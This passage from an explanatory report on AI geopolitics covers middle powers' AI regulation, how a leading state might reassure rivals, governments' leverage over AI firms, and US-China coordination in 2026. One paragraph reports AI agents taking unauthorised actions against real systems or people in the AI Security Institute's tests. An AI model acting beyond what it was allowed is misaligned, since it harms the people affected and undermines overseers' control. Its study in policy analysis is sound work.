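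The European Union has relied mainly on the size of its market. Its data-protection law changed company practices around the world because running one system was cheaper than running two. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about whether this can work for AI. A company can sell the same model everywhere and give its European customers more documents. But if European rules require changes to the model itself, the company may prefer to sell the safer version worldwide.

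Anton Leicht, a critic of these efforts, argues that middle powers can do little to control the development of advanced AI. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his view, the EU has repeatedly delayed putting its AI Act into effect, and the United States will not let international agreements bind it. Without leading AI companies of their own, middle powers suffer much of the disruption and get few of the profits. Leicht advises them to concentrate on how AI is used.

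To see what middle powers had done, Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, as of 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions on assessing serious risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous behaviour and reporting incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions covered at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Prohibitions addressed how people use AI nearly four times as often as what AI systems can do. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction examined had a binding rule requiring developers to evaluate their models.

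These rules would do little to stop a leader, because most apply only after a developer has built a dangerous system and someone has used it. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries could strengthen their own laws without waiting for a treaty. But a South Korean or Brazilian law can restrict only what an American company does in that country, unless the market is important enough for the company to change its product everywhere.

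Middle powers have made more progress in observing AI than in controlling it. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 cases in which AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against real systems or people during its tests. Such reports could help a coalition recognise a threat, but almost none of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues studied has the power to act on what it finds.

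Some countries may gain more by staying on good terms with both sides. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states". They delay commitments, cooperate with each great power on some matters but not others, and try to reconcile competing rules. Tran argues that they gain influence because the United States and China cannot verify each other's claims about AI. A country that both sides trusted could inspect data centres and certify its findings, which a sabotage agreement would need.

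A country that joins a coalition against a leader loses its value as a neutral inspector. All three countries have joined Pax Silica, the American supply partnership, so China might already doubt their neutrality. Waiting to see who wins is safe for them only if the winner will still need their cooperation.

### How a leader could reassure others

Other states would have less reason to attack a leader if they believed it would leave them alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so.

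Patell and Guest identify two main difficulties. The power to dominate others could be worth so much that no penalty would deter a government from breaking its promise. Intentions can also change if a new government takes office or the present one becomes more ambitious as its power grows. A rival could therefore believe that American leaders are sincere today and still fear what the United States might do in ten years.

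A public promise helps only if someone will punish a government for breaking it. American voters might not mind if their government broke a promise to China and gained from it. Other countries normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in future, but a country that dominated them would not need their cooperation.

Patell and Guest think promises would be more convincing if the United States made them impossible to break. For example, it could limit what its AI systems are able or willing to do. Delaney suggests developers could instruct American AI never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to build a replacement AI without this rule. He doubts the United States would want to restrict itself so much. Rivals would also need to inspect the system, and might still suspect there was a second system without the rule.

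However, the leader may not need to remove all of a rival's doubts. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that dominance is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would achieve it and a 40% chance that the United States would abuse it. It would then see a 10% risk of losing its independence. Persuading it that abuse is half as likely would cut that risk to 5%, which could be enough to make war seem the worse option. This reassurance may also only have to last until the rival catches up.

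Even a sincere government would face suspicion of American companies. Patell and Guest cite a study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind AI system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Reassuring China might therefore require promises about private companies too.

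An aggressive leader would also benefit from making reassuring promises, because other countries might then put off uniting against it until it was too late to stop it from dominating. Being able to inspect or disable the leader's systems is safer for those countries than relying on promises, since they could still act if the leader turned out to be lying.

### Firms and their governments

A company that threatened to dominate others would face opponents much sooner than a state would, because its own government could act against it without military force. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's sale of about $34 billion of shares two days before trading was due to begin.

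Even a firm with its own army may be unable to resist a government. By 1803, according to the historian William Dalrymple, the East India Company had about 200,000 soldiers, twice as many as the British army. But its soldiers were in India, while its directors and many of its shareholders were in Britain, and it needed Parliament to renew its charter. Parliament gradually restricted its powers and took over its territories in 1858, after a rebellion in India. An AI company with data centres around the world would similarly depend on the governments of the countries where it kept its staff, money and machines.

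Governments also face legal limits. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later, and the owners got their mills back. Other legal action can take years. The American government sued Standard Oil in 1906 but did not win the right to break it up until 1911. Davidson's hypothetical company would have only six to nine months to outgrow the world, so a similar lawsuit would come much too late.

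A company would have the best chance of resisting its government if:

- the government needed its AI for defence or administration and could not quickly replace it;
- officials did not understand what the company was building;
- the company could act faster than courts and legislatures; or
- the government feared that restraining it would let a foreign rival win.

The last condition already gives companies some protection. Abecassis suggests that a government may let its companies race towards superintelligence for fear of spoiling its own chance of winning. The first condition may become more important as governments use more AI. Patell and Guest note that the United States has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military contracts worth up to $200 million each. With four suppliers, the government could replace any one of them, but its position would be much weaker if one company's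 AI became far better than the rest.

Other companies can also withhold what a firm needs. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. It proposed 12 November as the date, which gave Cursor about 11 weeks to prepare. Cursor makes a programming tool that relies on AI models, and its new owner, SpaceX, also owns the developer of Grok, a rival to OpenAI's models. Cursor could use Grok or buy models from other companies, so losing OpenAI's models was more likely to make its product worse or more expensive than to put it out of business. The supplier in this case was itself a leading developer, whereas a coalition would need a leader's suppliers to cut it off.

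Competitors could restrain each other more effectively by agreeing on common limits, but competition law may forbid some such agreements. The competitors would also need a way to detect cheating. A government could solve both problems by making the limits law and sending in inspectors.

### How far coordination had gone by autumn 2026

Governments and companies took some steps towards coordination in September 2026. After President Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree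 on trade, AI cooperation*.

An incident channel could help keep the conflict limited, which is the third premise of MAIM. If a training run failed suspiciously or AI agents attacked a foreign network, each government could ask the other what had happened before it retaliated. But to check the answers, they would need the inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja hope for, or a third country that both sides trust.

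On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Outside auditors could notice a dangerous project sooner than the government would. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". On the same day he promised never to "stifle" AI, which gave the companies little reason to fear that he would use the government's stronger powers against one that ignored its auditor.
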